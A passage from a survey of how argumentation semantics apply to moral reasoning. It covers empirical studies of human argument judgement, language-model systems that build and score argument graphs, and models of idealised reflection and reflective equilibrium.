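Later work has paid more attention to the initial strengths that gradual semantics needs. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) applies gradual semantics to a forum where people invite others to change their views. It calls the choice of these strengths critical but underexplored, and compares several ways to set them.

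*Predicting Human Judgement in Online Debates with Argumentation* (Oluokun, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of initial strengths can change the predicted verdict. The debates come from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model labels each comment as attacking or supporting the one it answers, and a gradual semantics then gives a strength to the claim that the person did nothing wrong. In one thread, every comment supported the one above it, yet the DF-QuAD semantics left the main claim below 0.5 and so predicted the wrong verdict when the initial strengths were 0.1. It predicted the right verdict when they were raised to 0.4.

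They therefore tuned the initial strengths on part of their 823 threads and tested them on the rest. Across four semantics and two ways of setting the strengths, the predictions had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Always predicting that the person did nothing wrong would score about 0.64 if the test threads had the same mix of verdicts as the whole set. One way of setting the strengths uses upvotes, which is partly circular because the forum takes its verdict from the most upvoted top-level comment. But DF-QuAD did almost as well when every comment started with the same strength (0.819 compared with 0.825), so most of its success came from the pattern of attacks and supports.

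*Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates* (Pireaud, David and colleagues, 2026) goes further and learns the weights from 600 debates whose participants rated their agreement with the topic before and after the debate. The researchers also had to extract the graphs from ordinary text. The best of the four language models they tried reached 89.5% agreement with experts on how to divide the text into units, but only 44.3% on which units support or attack which. Kialo's users and moderators do this work by hand, so the measurements of reading order may not apply to debates where a program has to identify these relations.

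## Experiments on whether people judge as the theory does

The studies of online debates assumed that the semantics' verdict on the whole debate was right. But if people read every argument, agreed on the graph and still rejected the verdict, it would be hard to call that verdict the result of their own reflection. Researchers have therefore asked people to judge small sets of arguments and compared their answers with the semantics' verdicts. Cerutti, Cramer and colleagues (2021) survey such work in a handbook chapter, *Empirical cognitive studies about formal argumentation*. Very few of the arguments in these experiments are moral, but the experiments test rules that any moral use of the method relies on.

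### Confidence after an answered objection

Suppose C attacks B and B attacks A. All of Dung's semantics accept A because C defends it, and they accept it as fully as if nobody had raised B. This recovery is called *reinstatement*. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested it on 20 people approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one of their six sets of arguments, A is that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt. B is that the battery was new today, so it is working. C is that the garage was closed today, so the battery can't be new. Participants rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) after reading A alone, then A and B, then all three.

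Average confidence in A's conclusion was 5.9 at first, fell to 4.0 with B and rose to 5.2 with C, so it regained 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost. Rahwan and colleagues measured the effects by partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a change accounts for after excluding other sources of variation. It was 0.59 for the fall, 0.34 for the recovery and 0.32 for the gap that remained.

They suggest that people suspend their doubts for the sake of an experiment, and that an objection from the experimenter brings some of these doubts back. Their own check on the materials points to a simpler explanation, which is that C made people unsure about B but did not lead them to reject it. A separate group of 18 people rated B's conclusion at 5.1 when they saw B alone and 4.1, close to the scale's midpoint of 4, when they also saw C. Someone who still thinks the battery may be new has good reason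 to be less confident that the car will halt.

Gradual semantics such as DF-QuAD also give an incomplete recovery, so some researchers cite the Dubai results in support of them. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen ran three online experiments to look for other explanations of those results. They recruited 390 people, of whom 309 completed the task.

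The first experiment repeated the original procedure and found the same pattern, with average confidence of 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after all three arguments. In the second, people saw all three arguments at once and gave one rating. It averaged 5.12, which was not significantly different from 5.21, so showing the arguments together didn't remove the effect. In the third, people first read general versions of the arguments, such as that a car will halt if its battery isn't working, which warned them about possible objections. Their ratings were higher throughout, but the gap between A alone and all three arguments remained.

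In the second experiment, people who rated A at each step ended up about as confident as people who considered the whole set at once, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to form a view as the arguments come in. But A always came first, even in the version that showed everything together, so we can't tell whether people would have ended up with a different view if they had started with B. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people may give more credence to what they hear first, or may assume that the latest argument is the attacker.

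Rahwan and colleagues conclude that a program that argues with people may do better not to bring up an objection, even one it can answer. Designers of a procedure for moral reflection can't follow this advice, because the procedure's purpose is to expose views to objections. They should expect people to end up somewhat less confident in a view after an objection to it has been answered than in a view that nobody has challenged.

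### Ties and circles

In a second study, Rahwan and colleagues gave some of 47 new participants a graph in which two arguments, C and D, attack both B and each other. In one example, the arguments are that Cody can't escape by flying because he does not fly (A), that he flies because he is a bird (B), that he is a rabbit (C), and that he is a cat (D). If either C or D is right, Cody isn't a bird. The family dinner example had the same structure.

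The grounded extension of such a graph is empty, but both preferred extensions contain A. Participants' confidence in A recovered about as much as it did with a single defender, regardless of whether they thought C or D was the better argument. Their answers therefore fit sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics better than they fit the grounded semantics.

Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, tested 130 students at the University of Luxembourg on these two graphs and a third, in which C, D and E attack one another in a circle and all three attack B. Each student judged every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed the set in a group of three to five, and then gave a final individual judgement. Cramer and Guillaume added the discussion because earlier research had found that groups solve logical puzzles better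 than individuals. They analysed only the final judgements, so their results don't show whether the discussion corrected mistakes or made people conform.

For the graph with two rival defenders, the preferred semantics correctly predicted 100% of the answers about A and B when the arguments cited scientific publications, 97.5% when they concerned a calculation tool, and 67.5% when they came from news reports. One of the news arguments claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and Cramer and Guillaume suspect that some students rejected it simply because they found it implausible.

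The circle was a harder test for Dung's theory. The grounded and preferred semantics leave all five arguments undecided, which matched only 12% of the answers about A and B. In 56% of cases, students accepted A or rejected B, as a semantics called *CF2* predicts.

CF2 evaluates a graph part by part. Two arguments belong to the same part if a chain of attacks leads from each to the other. Starting with the parts that no other part attacks, CF2 selects from each a maximal set of arguments with no attacks among them, deletes the arguments in other parts that the selected ones attack, and repeats the process on what remains. In the circle, it can select C, D or E. Each choice defeats B, so all three extensions contain A.

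Within a part, CF2 lists every choice that the reasoner who takes arguments one by one could make. Unlike that reasoner, it respects the direction of attacks between parts. In the promise example it gives {P, S} and {Q, S}, as the preferred semantics does, and avoids the bad outcome {P, R}. However, CF2 does not require a position to answer every attack on it. If an extension includes C from the circle, one of the other two arguments attacks C and nothing in the extension attacks that argument back.

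Because only 25 students, in five groups, had judged the circle, Cramer and Guillaume tested 61 students on twelve graphs with 60 arguments in total in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019). Each student judged six of the graphs and again discussed them in a group. The students imagined looking for treasure on an island where some islanders lie. In a typical argument, Greg says that Hans is untrustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well. This argument attacks any argument that relies on Hans.

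| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 coherent students | 27 coherent students who departed from the grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |

The figures are the percentages of answers that each semantics predicted correctly. Students counted as coherent if more than 80% of their answers were consistent with each other, as when a student accepted one argument and rejected another that it attacked. Three other semantics did worse than CF2 in every column.

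The grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who always ticked "undecided" would have matched it 80% of the time. Cramer and Guillaume think some students used this kind of shortcut. The last column includes only students who were selected partly because they disagreed with the grounded semantics, so it can't be used to compare that semantics fairly with the others. It does suggest that CF2 describes these students better than the preferred semantics does.

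CF2 did worse on a graph with a circle of six arguments. It lets someone accept every second argument in the circle, but also just two arguments on opposite sides, even though neither is defended against its attacker. The students' answers about two arguments that depended on the circle were closer to what the preferred semantics predicts. *SCF2* (2019) proposes a related semantics that, like CF2 and the grounded semantics, predicted the answers better than the preferred semantics did. Its designers already had these data, so this was not an independent test.

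The students also had some training in the rules. The instructions told them to trust an islander unless they had a good reason not to, and worked examples showed them how to judge a one-way attack and a mutual one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people extend simple rules to complicated graphs than of whether they would use those rules unprompted.

### Disagreement about which arguments attack which

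All these comparisons assume that participants had the researchers' graph in mind. Before their first study, Cramer and Guillaume asked 27 students to judge pairs of arguments, including those from Dubai, and asked 14 researchers in argumentation directly about the attacks. Where Rahwan and colleagues had intended an attack to be one-way, only 17% of the students' judgements and 44% of the researchers' treated it as one-way. Most treated it as mutual. This is understandable, because B concludes that the battery is working and A starts from the claim that it isn't, so each contradicts the other.

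If both attacks in the chain are mutual, the preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B}, and A is no longer sceptically accepted. Participants who lost some confidence in A may therefore have been judging as Dung's theory does, but on a different graph. For their own first study, Cramer and Guillaume chose materials that students had read as intended in 77% of cases. For the island, they used attacks on a source's trustworthiness, which people more readily see as one-way.

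Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, asked people to identify the links between statements themselves. They recruited 69 people online and collected 40 responses to each of two dialogues about flu vaccines. At each of five stages, participants rated their agreement with every statement and said whether one statement was a reason for or against another. The table gives some of the answers for the first dialogue.

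| Link | Against | For | Related, but unsure how | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "flu shots would be good for hospital staff" to "hospital staff don't need them" | 60.5% | 31.5% | 8% | 0% |
| From "the vaccine does not cause flu" to "the vaccine causes flu" | 52.5% | 22.5% | 20% | 5% |
| From "a mask is not enough protection" to "flu shots would be good for hospital staff" | 10% | 84% | 6% | 0% |

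Polberg and Hunter had intended the first two links as attacks. They had drawn no link in the third case, where one statement defends the other by attacking the claim that masks are enough. Most people described this as support. Defence can explain many, but not all, of the supports that people reported, so Polberg and Hunter favour graphs that record support separately. In the first dialogue, no more than half the participants identified all the intended attacks at any stage, and only 7 of the 40 did so at every stage.

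Some of these answers are surely mistakes, since "the vaccine does not cause flu" is no reason to think that it does. Others come from different beliefs about the facts. In the second dialogue, one speaker says that the vaccine contains only stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics, and the other replies that it contains a preservative called thimerosal. Polberg and Hunter meant the reply as an attack, but 19% of answers called it support. Some participants took thimerosal to be a stabiliser, and on that assumption the reply does support the first claim.

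Participants also used degrees of agreement that "accept", "reject" and "undecided" can't express. They relied on knowledge they did not always disclose, and correct new information did not always change their minds. Polberg and Hunter suggest representing disagreement about the graph by giving each version of it a probability. In the promise example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the report that the crew has left attacks the report that it is there, but not the reverse, and a 30% chance that each attacks the other. Under the preferred semantics, the report that the crew has left is then sceptically accepted with probability 0.7.

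In a moral dispute, such a number could hide why people disagree. If 30% of a committee draw an attack arrow differently, it matters whether they misread the argument or noticed something the others missed. If the committee marks the disputed attack as merely possible, as in the police system's method, it can see whether it needs to settle that question.

### The few moral arguments

The experiments by Rahwan, by Cramer and Guillaume, by Bezou Vrakatseli and by Polberg and Hunter together use 30 different sets of arguments. Only one set, which Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues added to the Dubai materials, is clearly moral. Argument A is that animals have a right to be left unharmed, so we should ban animal testing. Argument B is that animals are very unlike humans and so have no such right. Argument C, a reply to B, is that animals resemble us in anatomy, physiology and behaviour. Ratings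 for this set did not stand out from the rest, which Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues take as a sign that participants were impartial. This is weak evidence of impartiality, because strong opinions on opposite sides can produce an ordinary average.

*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* is much closer to the moral use of the method. Its first experiment gave 64 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, a version of Hal's insulin case, with Hal renamed Martina. The students said which values each argument promoted, ranked life against property, marked which arguments were incompatible and which defeated which, and chose the arguments that won the debate.

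In four experiments, people accepted arguments mostly according to how important they thought the arguments' values were, regardless of the attacks and defeats they saw. They often thought that an argument promoted several values to different degrees. They seldom accepted arguments that the theory calls objectively acceptable, meaning acceptable under every ranking of values, unless those arguments promoted values they shared. This is a problem for the claim that such arguments give opponents common ground.

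However, the wording of the first experiment suggests that some of the disagreement is reasonable. In Bench-Capon's graph, nothing attacks D, so even people who put property first should accept it. But in the experiment, D was the claim that Martina does not have to replace the insulin, which someone who cares most about property has an obvious reason to reject. People who put life first should accept both A and B, but A was the claim that Martina can take the insulin and B was the claim that she can't, so a student who refused to accept both was avoiding a contradiction. With this wording, the graph needs more attacks, which would change the theory's predictions.

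People also tended to change how they ranked the values according to how they felt about the conclusion, a finding that is harder to excuse. Value-based argumentation is supposed to start with a ranking and derive a verdict from it. If people adjust the ranking to get the verdict they want, the graph only reflects what they already thought.

### Whether to correct the theory or the people

When people's answers differ from the theory's, the semantics may be a bad standard, or people may be making mistakes. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn against inferring too quickly how people should argue from how they do. Psychologists have found that people are poor at reasoning about probabilities, but few would revise probability theory for that reason. On this view, the graph is useful for moral questions because its result can differ from our own judgment, and a person who rejects that result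 may need to look again at the objection she is ignoring.

But the case for any particular semantics is weaker than the case for probability theory. Rahwan and colleagues point out that researchers usually defend a semantics by appealing to their own intuitions about examples or general principles. It would be odd to count those intuitions as evidence and dismiss everyone else's. If the semantics is at fault, people who use it for moral reflection should choose a better one before they know what verdict it will produce.

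Neither conclusion fits all the results. The incomplete recovery of confidence need not be a mistake, because a person can accept an argument and still be less sure of it after a serious objection. A moral verdict could come with a note of how strong the answered objections were. The shifting value rankings, however, look like an error a standard should correct.

The circle of three gives the best reason to doubt Dung's semantics. With two rival defenders, people accept A because either defender would defeat B. Strictly, two witnesses who call each other liars may both be lying, in which case B stands. If we ignore that possibility for two witnesses, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't for three. A defender of the preferred semantics can reply that each of two rivals attacks its attacker, whereas none of the three in the circle does. That reply will appeal to people who think a moral position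 must be able to meet every objection to it. CF2 also has a drawback, which Cramer and Guillaume note. When arguments come from rules, it can violate closure, so people could accept some claims without accepting what strictly follows from them.

Someone who rejects a verdict should first check whether the graph represents her view of the question. If it omits an argument or includes an attack she disputes, she can correct it, as long as she gives a reason for any attack she withdraws. If she accepts the whole graph and still rejects the verdict, she has to choose between her judgement and the semantics. Rahwan and colleagues, Cramer and Guillaume, and Polberg and Hunter measured what people conclude alone or after discussion. They did not test whether people who disagree with a verdict accept it once they see how it follows from the graph.

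## Language models that build and defend moral arguments

The researchers who tested people's judgements wrote the arguments themselves and decided in advance which attacked which. This is slow for a large debate, so other researchers have used language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. The model writes the arguments and marks or scores the attacks, and a separate program applies a fixed rule to the resulting graph. That program always gives the same verdict for the same graph, but the model may produce a different graph if it is run again.

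### Arguments for and against one claim

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) describe an early system of this kind in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. Given a claim, the language model writes one supporting and one attacking argument, unless it finds nothing convincing to say. In a deeper version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of these. The model then scores every argument between 0 and 1, and DF-QuAD, one of the gradual semantics used for online debates, combines the scores. The claim counts as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

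The test claims concerned common misconceptions, general questions that take some reasoning, and medical problems, and none were moral claims. Freedman and colleagues compared the system with asking the model for a direct answer, a numerical confidence, or step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 500 claims of each kind.

| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medicine |
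|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Numerical confidence | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Two arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Six arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Two arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Six arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

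The system did about as well as the simpler methods when the claim's starting score was the model's own confidence. It usually did worse when the starting score was a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments counted. Much of its accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's confidence before any arguments are considered. In one example, about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. The DF-QuAD formula implies a starting score of about 0.71, so the arguments added only about 0.04.

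The system's main advantage is that people can inspect the graph and correct it. In another example, a user lowers the strength of a badly reasoned attack from 0.9 to 0.5, and the verdict changes from false to true, which is the right answer. DF-QuAD guarantees that raising the strength of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim. In a moral dispute, though, there is no answer key to check whether the user corrected a mistake or just got the verdict she wanted.

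*MArgE*, a system from 2025, has several language models assess a claim together. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested Freedman and colleagues' method with a newer model on six sets of debates. The model had to predict an outcome, such as which side won or whether a comment changed someone's mind. It was correct 74.4% of the time when asked directly, 65.7% with the method's shallower graph and 64.6% with the deeper one. Han and colleagues reached 78.4% by having the model argue from the viewpoint of each actual speaker and by using a second model's estimate as the claim's starting score. That second model scored 77.0% alone, so the arguments again added little.

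Their other method does compute Dung's grounded extension. Each argument is a piece of evidence about a factual claim. A language model marks which pieces contradict each other, and the more credible piece attacks the less credible one, so attacks cannot form a cycle. The method then tells the language model which pieces the extension contains, and the model makes the final decision. This worked better on all three datasets than answering from the same evidence without a graph, although on one of them, also showing the model the rejected evidence worked better still.

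If two contradictory pieces are equally credible, however, neither attacks the other, and the extension can contain both. This breaks the consistency requirement that Caminada and Amgoud set for accepted conclusions. Letting the two attack each other would avoid this but leave them tied. For moral arguments, someone would also have to replace credibility with a ranking of values.

### Ranking all the arguments in a debate

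Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, rank whole debates. A language model reads each ordered pair of arguments separately and scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the first attacks the second. A debate of 40 arguments takes 1,560 such scores. An argument defends another to the extent that it attacks the other's attackers. If W(i, j) is the score for i's attack on j, k's defence of j is the sum of W(k, i) × W(i, j) over every argument i. Each argument starts with strength 1, and the program repeatedly moves it most of the way towards

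(1 + 0.6 × total defence) ÷ (1 + total attack),

where each attack or defence counts in proportion to the current strength of the argument it comes from. When the strengths settle, the program sorts the arguments by strength.

Misra and colleagues had five models write 7,000 arguments on 50 motions and six other models judge them. They measured agreement among the judges with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

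| Method | Arguments written independently | Ten-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| Model ranks the arguments directly | 0.337 | 0.309 |
| Same, after reading a definition of a well-defended argument | 0.393 | 0.064 |
| Model scores attacks, formula ranks | 0.623 | 0.626 |

Two judges put about a third of all pairs of arguments in opposite orders when they ranked the arguments directly, but about 19% with the formula. In one debate, a case for requiring search warrants came between 5th and 20th when the judges ranked directly, but 1st or 2nd for every judge with the formula.

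The middle row is a reason to leave the calculation to a program. Those judges had to work out from the text which arguments had good defences, and their rankings barely agreed in the ten-turn debates. This doesn't show how accurately they would evaluate a graph they were given, but a program can evaluate one exactly.

Some of the motions are moral, such as allowing the sale of human organs, and the writers had to produce moral arguments as well as economic, legal, political, social and technological ones. On the moral arguments alone, the judges' agreement, measured here by rank correlation, was 0.738 with the formula and 0.419 without it. But the study measured only agreement, and Misra and colleagues say that their scores do not measure truth or ethical correctness.

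The formula also differs from Dung's rules. If every attack in the promise example has a score of 1, the strengths settle at about 1.07 for P (keep the promise), 1.00 for S (the crew has left), 0.81 for Q (stay with the stranger) and 0.50 for R (a crew is there). Dung's rules leave P and Q tied, but the formula ranks P above Q, partly because R still counts against Q after S has refuted R. P even ranks above S, which nothing attacks, because P attacks its own attacker and so counts as its own defender. That conflicts with one of Misra and colleagues' conditions, that an unattacked argument should not rank below an attacked one.

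### When the same text gives different graphs

If a model finds an attack on one run and misses it on the next, the same fixed rule can give a different verdict. In the promise example, suppose a model scores S's attack on R at 0.65 and the other attacks at 0.8 or more. If a program keeps every attack above 0.6, it produces the original graph, and the grounded extension is {S}. If the cut-off is 0.7, the program drops S's attack on R, and the grounded extension becomes {P, R, S}. The woman then goes to her friend, accepting both that a crew is with the stranger and that the crew has left.

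Language models differ considerably in how often they judge that one argument attacks another. In a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, some of Misra and colleagues' judges gave an attack score above 0 to over 95% of ordered pairs of arguments, while others did so for only 50–65%. The judges mostly agreed on which attacks were stronger, which is enough to produce similar rankings, but Dung's semantics requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each attack exists.

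How a program reads a model's answers can matter as much as which model it uses. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two ways of labelling the links in the same debates. One uses only the model's answer, and the other also uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The first method labelled 32.6% of the links as attacks, and the second labelled 45.6%. People were attacking their own arguments in 17.8% of the attacks found by the first method, compared with 7.2% for the second. People sometimes contradict themselves, but many of these self-attacks are probably errors.

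The arguments themselves can vary too. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted the claims from the same piece of reasoning three times and found that the average overlap between runs (the Jaccard coefficient) was 0.89 for one model and 0.79 for another. With about 25 claims per run, an overlap of 0.79 means that each of two runs has about three claims the other lacks, though some of these may differ only in wording. The comparison covers only claims. Attacks may vary more, since each depends on two arguments.

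Whether the attacks are right is harder to measure. Misra and colleagues used 12 pages from a debating website where editors had paired each of 152 points with a counterpoint. Their judges gave attacks by these counterpoints an average score of 0.76, and other possible attacks on the same points 0.38. The editors' counterpoint ranked first for 23% of points and in the top five for 67%. This is far better than chance, and the misses aren't all mistakes, because other arguments on the page may attack the point just as strongly. In the persuasion study by Pireaud and colleagues, the best model agreed with experts on fewer than half of the links.

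A second language model can't reliably check an argument graph. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) gave a reviewing model 112 human-drawn graphs. The model found nearly all the structural faults the researchers planted, such as circular support. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its answer changed across three identical requests for 6.2% of them. It objected more often to graphs with exceptions, sometimes because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. Moral arguments contain many exceptions, so this confusion could reverse a verdict.

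Bąba and Chudziak propose checking a graph's structure with ordinary programs, then using a solver to flag the graph if the text's main claim loses. This could catch a badly drawn graph of a single author's essay, but it would be risky for a moral debate, because people could end up redrawing the graph until the original thesis won.

The order in which two arguments are presented can also affect which one a model prefers. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) showed a small model 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders and asked which argument was better. Its preference changed with the order in 29.9% of pairs, and a larger model's preference changed in about 10%. In ASPIC+, where a preference can cancel an attack, such a change could reverse a one-way attack. A cautious approach would be to query the model in both orders and treat a changed answer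 as no preference, which leaves a tie.

The Dutch police use a method for incomplete graphs that could also help when a model extracts an attack in some runs but not others. One could extract the graph several times, mark any attack that appears in only some runs as possible, and check whether the verdict stays the same whichever of those attacks are included. Even a verdict that stays the same could depend on an attack that every run missed.

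### Putting critical questions to a model

A reliable graph is little use if the arguments in it are poor. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested how well nine models could defend their answers to 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred option. They did not build an argument graph or compute extensions.

Henselmans and colleagues used the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue of common types of argument, which gives critical questions that anyone using each type should be able to answer. Someone who argues from good consequences, for example, should be able to say how likely those consequences are. A judging model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the type of argument and adapted its questions to the dilemma, and the tested model answered them. Two judging models then scored the answers from 1 to 3 on whether the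 claims were acceptable, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion. They also scored the defence as a whole. The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

They did this separately for a model's reasoning before its verdict and for the justification it gave the user. The last column of the table shows how often the two contained the same type of argument.

| Model | Average score | Defences that failed on some criterion | Same type of argument |
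|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | reasoning not readable |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people settled the rest. But only 18% of defences failed, and two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 was also the best performer, so it may have favoured its own defences. Henselmans and colleagues did check for the opposite bias with Claude, and found that GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences about as often as Claude did.

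The justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning on 20.5% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments that weigh an action against a value, the pattern that Atkinson and Bench-Capon used for Hal's case, made up about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. Some of the mismatch could be labelling error, since only one model identified the types and it may not label the same text consistently. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was only a summary that the company's software provides.

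The choice between a model's reasoning and its published answer still matters when building a graph, because each type of argument is open to different attacks. Suppose a model's reasoning is that Hal may take the insulin because life matters more than property, but the justification it gives the user is that taking it will have the best results. A critic who shows that the results would be bad defeats the justification but not the original reason. The justifications were also slightly harder to defend than the reasoning, so a program that builds its graph from published answers may end up with the weaker arguments.

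In failed defences, the model usually hedged under questioning and seldom contradicted itself. Henselmans and colleagues accept that narrowing a claim can be the right response to a good objection. A graph can record the change by adding the narrower claim as a new argument and keeping the original with its attackers.

### Rewarding a model for good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to improve a model's moral judgement by training it to argue well, also without computing extensions. They collected conflicts between two duties from four classic novels and kept the 156 in which a logic solver confirmed that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The model argued these dilemmas from five ethical viewpoints, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

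The model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, wrote eight answers to each prompt and then compared every pair itself, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The training rewarded the answers that won most often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on other material.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
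| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the way a user has framed a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more consistent, but its judgement was no better, and on two of the tests it was worse. A model can be consistent and still judge badly, since one that always chose the option with the longer description would never be swayed by the order. Likewise, a rule for judging an argument graph can give the same verdict for every order of arguments and still give a bad one. The training also didn't make the model consistent in general. When it judged pairs of arguments by other people, its preference changed with the order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9%.

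The experiment used one small model, with a single training run for each design, and picking the moral of a fable is only a rough test of moral judgement. Still, in two variants of the training, the model again became more consistent without judging better. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, cut the order effect to 2.1% and siding with the storyteller to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

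Training also made the model use "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Such answers may be harder to turn into a good graph, because a program can only record an attack on a premise if the text states the premise, and a phrase such as "even if" often introduces an objection. A model that accepts the user's framing is also less likely to argue that the framing is wrong. If Hal asks only how much he owes Carla for the insulin, the graph may leave out the objection that taking it put her life in danger.

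## Reflection on one's own values and the order of arguments

People who reflect on their own values can miss objections too, because where they start affects which questions they think to ask. This matters to anyone who defines good values as the ones a person would hold after ideal reflection. If the same person's reflection could lead to several different sets of values, the definition doesn't determine which set is good.

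Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a definition of this kind as the goal for a future superintelligent machine. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this to all of humanity. The machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together, but only where these wishes converge. He uses *spread* for cases where the outcome of this development is unpredictable, and *muddle* for cases where a person's wishes contradict one another. If there is too much of either, the machine should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely.

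According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The entry lists the possibility that human values do not converge as one of the proposal's main problems.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the more general view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. He finds this view appealing but doubts that it picks out a single set of values. Two idealised versions of him might read the same novels, learn the same facts and have the same experiences, but in a different order, and end up valuing very different things. Ordinary life often works like this. For example, someone might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with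 libertarians.

People have conflicting wishes about how to reflect, just as they do about other things, so we can't settle the matter simply by choosing the best procedure for reflection. To ask which procedure they would choose after ideal reflection, we would already need to know which reflection counts as ideal. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system.

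### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Carlsmith also complains that advocates of idealised reflection rarely explain in detail how it would work. A model of *reflective equilibrium* is probably the closest thing to a fully specified *value-reflection process*, a procedure for revising values by considering arguments. In reflective equilibrium, a person alternately revises her judgements and a set of principles, each in light of the other, until they fit. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference, and to John Rawls, who named it and brought it into ethics.

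Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned reflective equilibrium into a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. The model represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, connected by a fixed set of valid arguments. A person has *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. Three measures, each of the form 1 − x², assess the commitments and theory together.

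- *Account* measures how well the theory fits her commitments. To find x, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for each implication she hasn't accepted, then divide by the number of sentences, not counting negations.
- *Systematicity* rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. Here x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies.
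- *Faithfulness* measures how far she has kept her starting commitments. Here x is the number she has dropped or now denies, divided by the number of sentences.

The overall score is a weighted average of account, systematicity and faithfulness, with weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1 in the main examples. The person first picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

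The main test case has seven sentences without any content, which we can fill in with claims about promises.

| Sentence | According to s1 | According to s2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1: People should always do whatever does the most good. | true | false |
| s2: People should never break a promise. | false | true |
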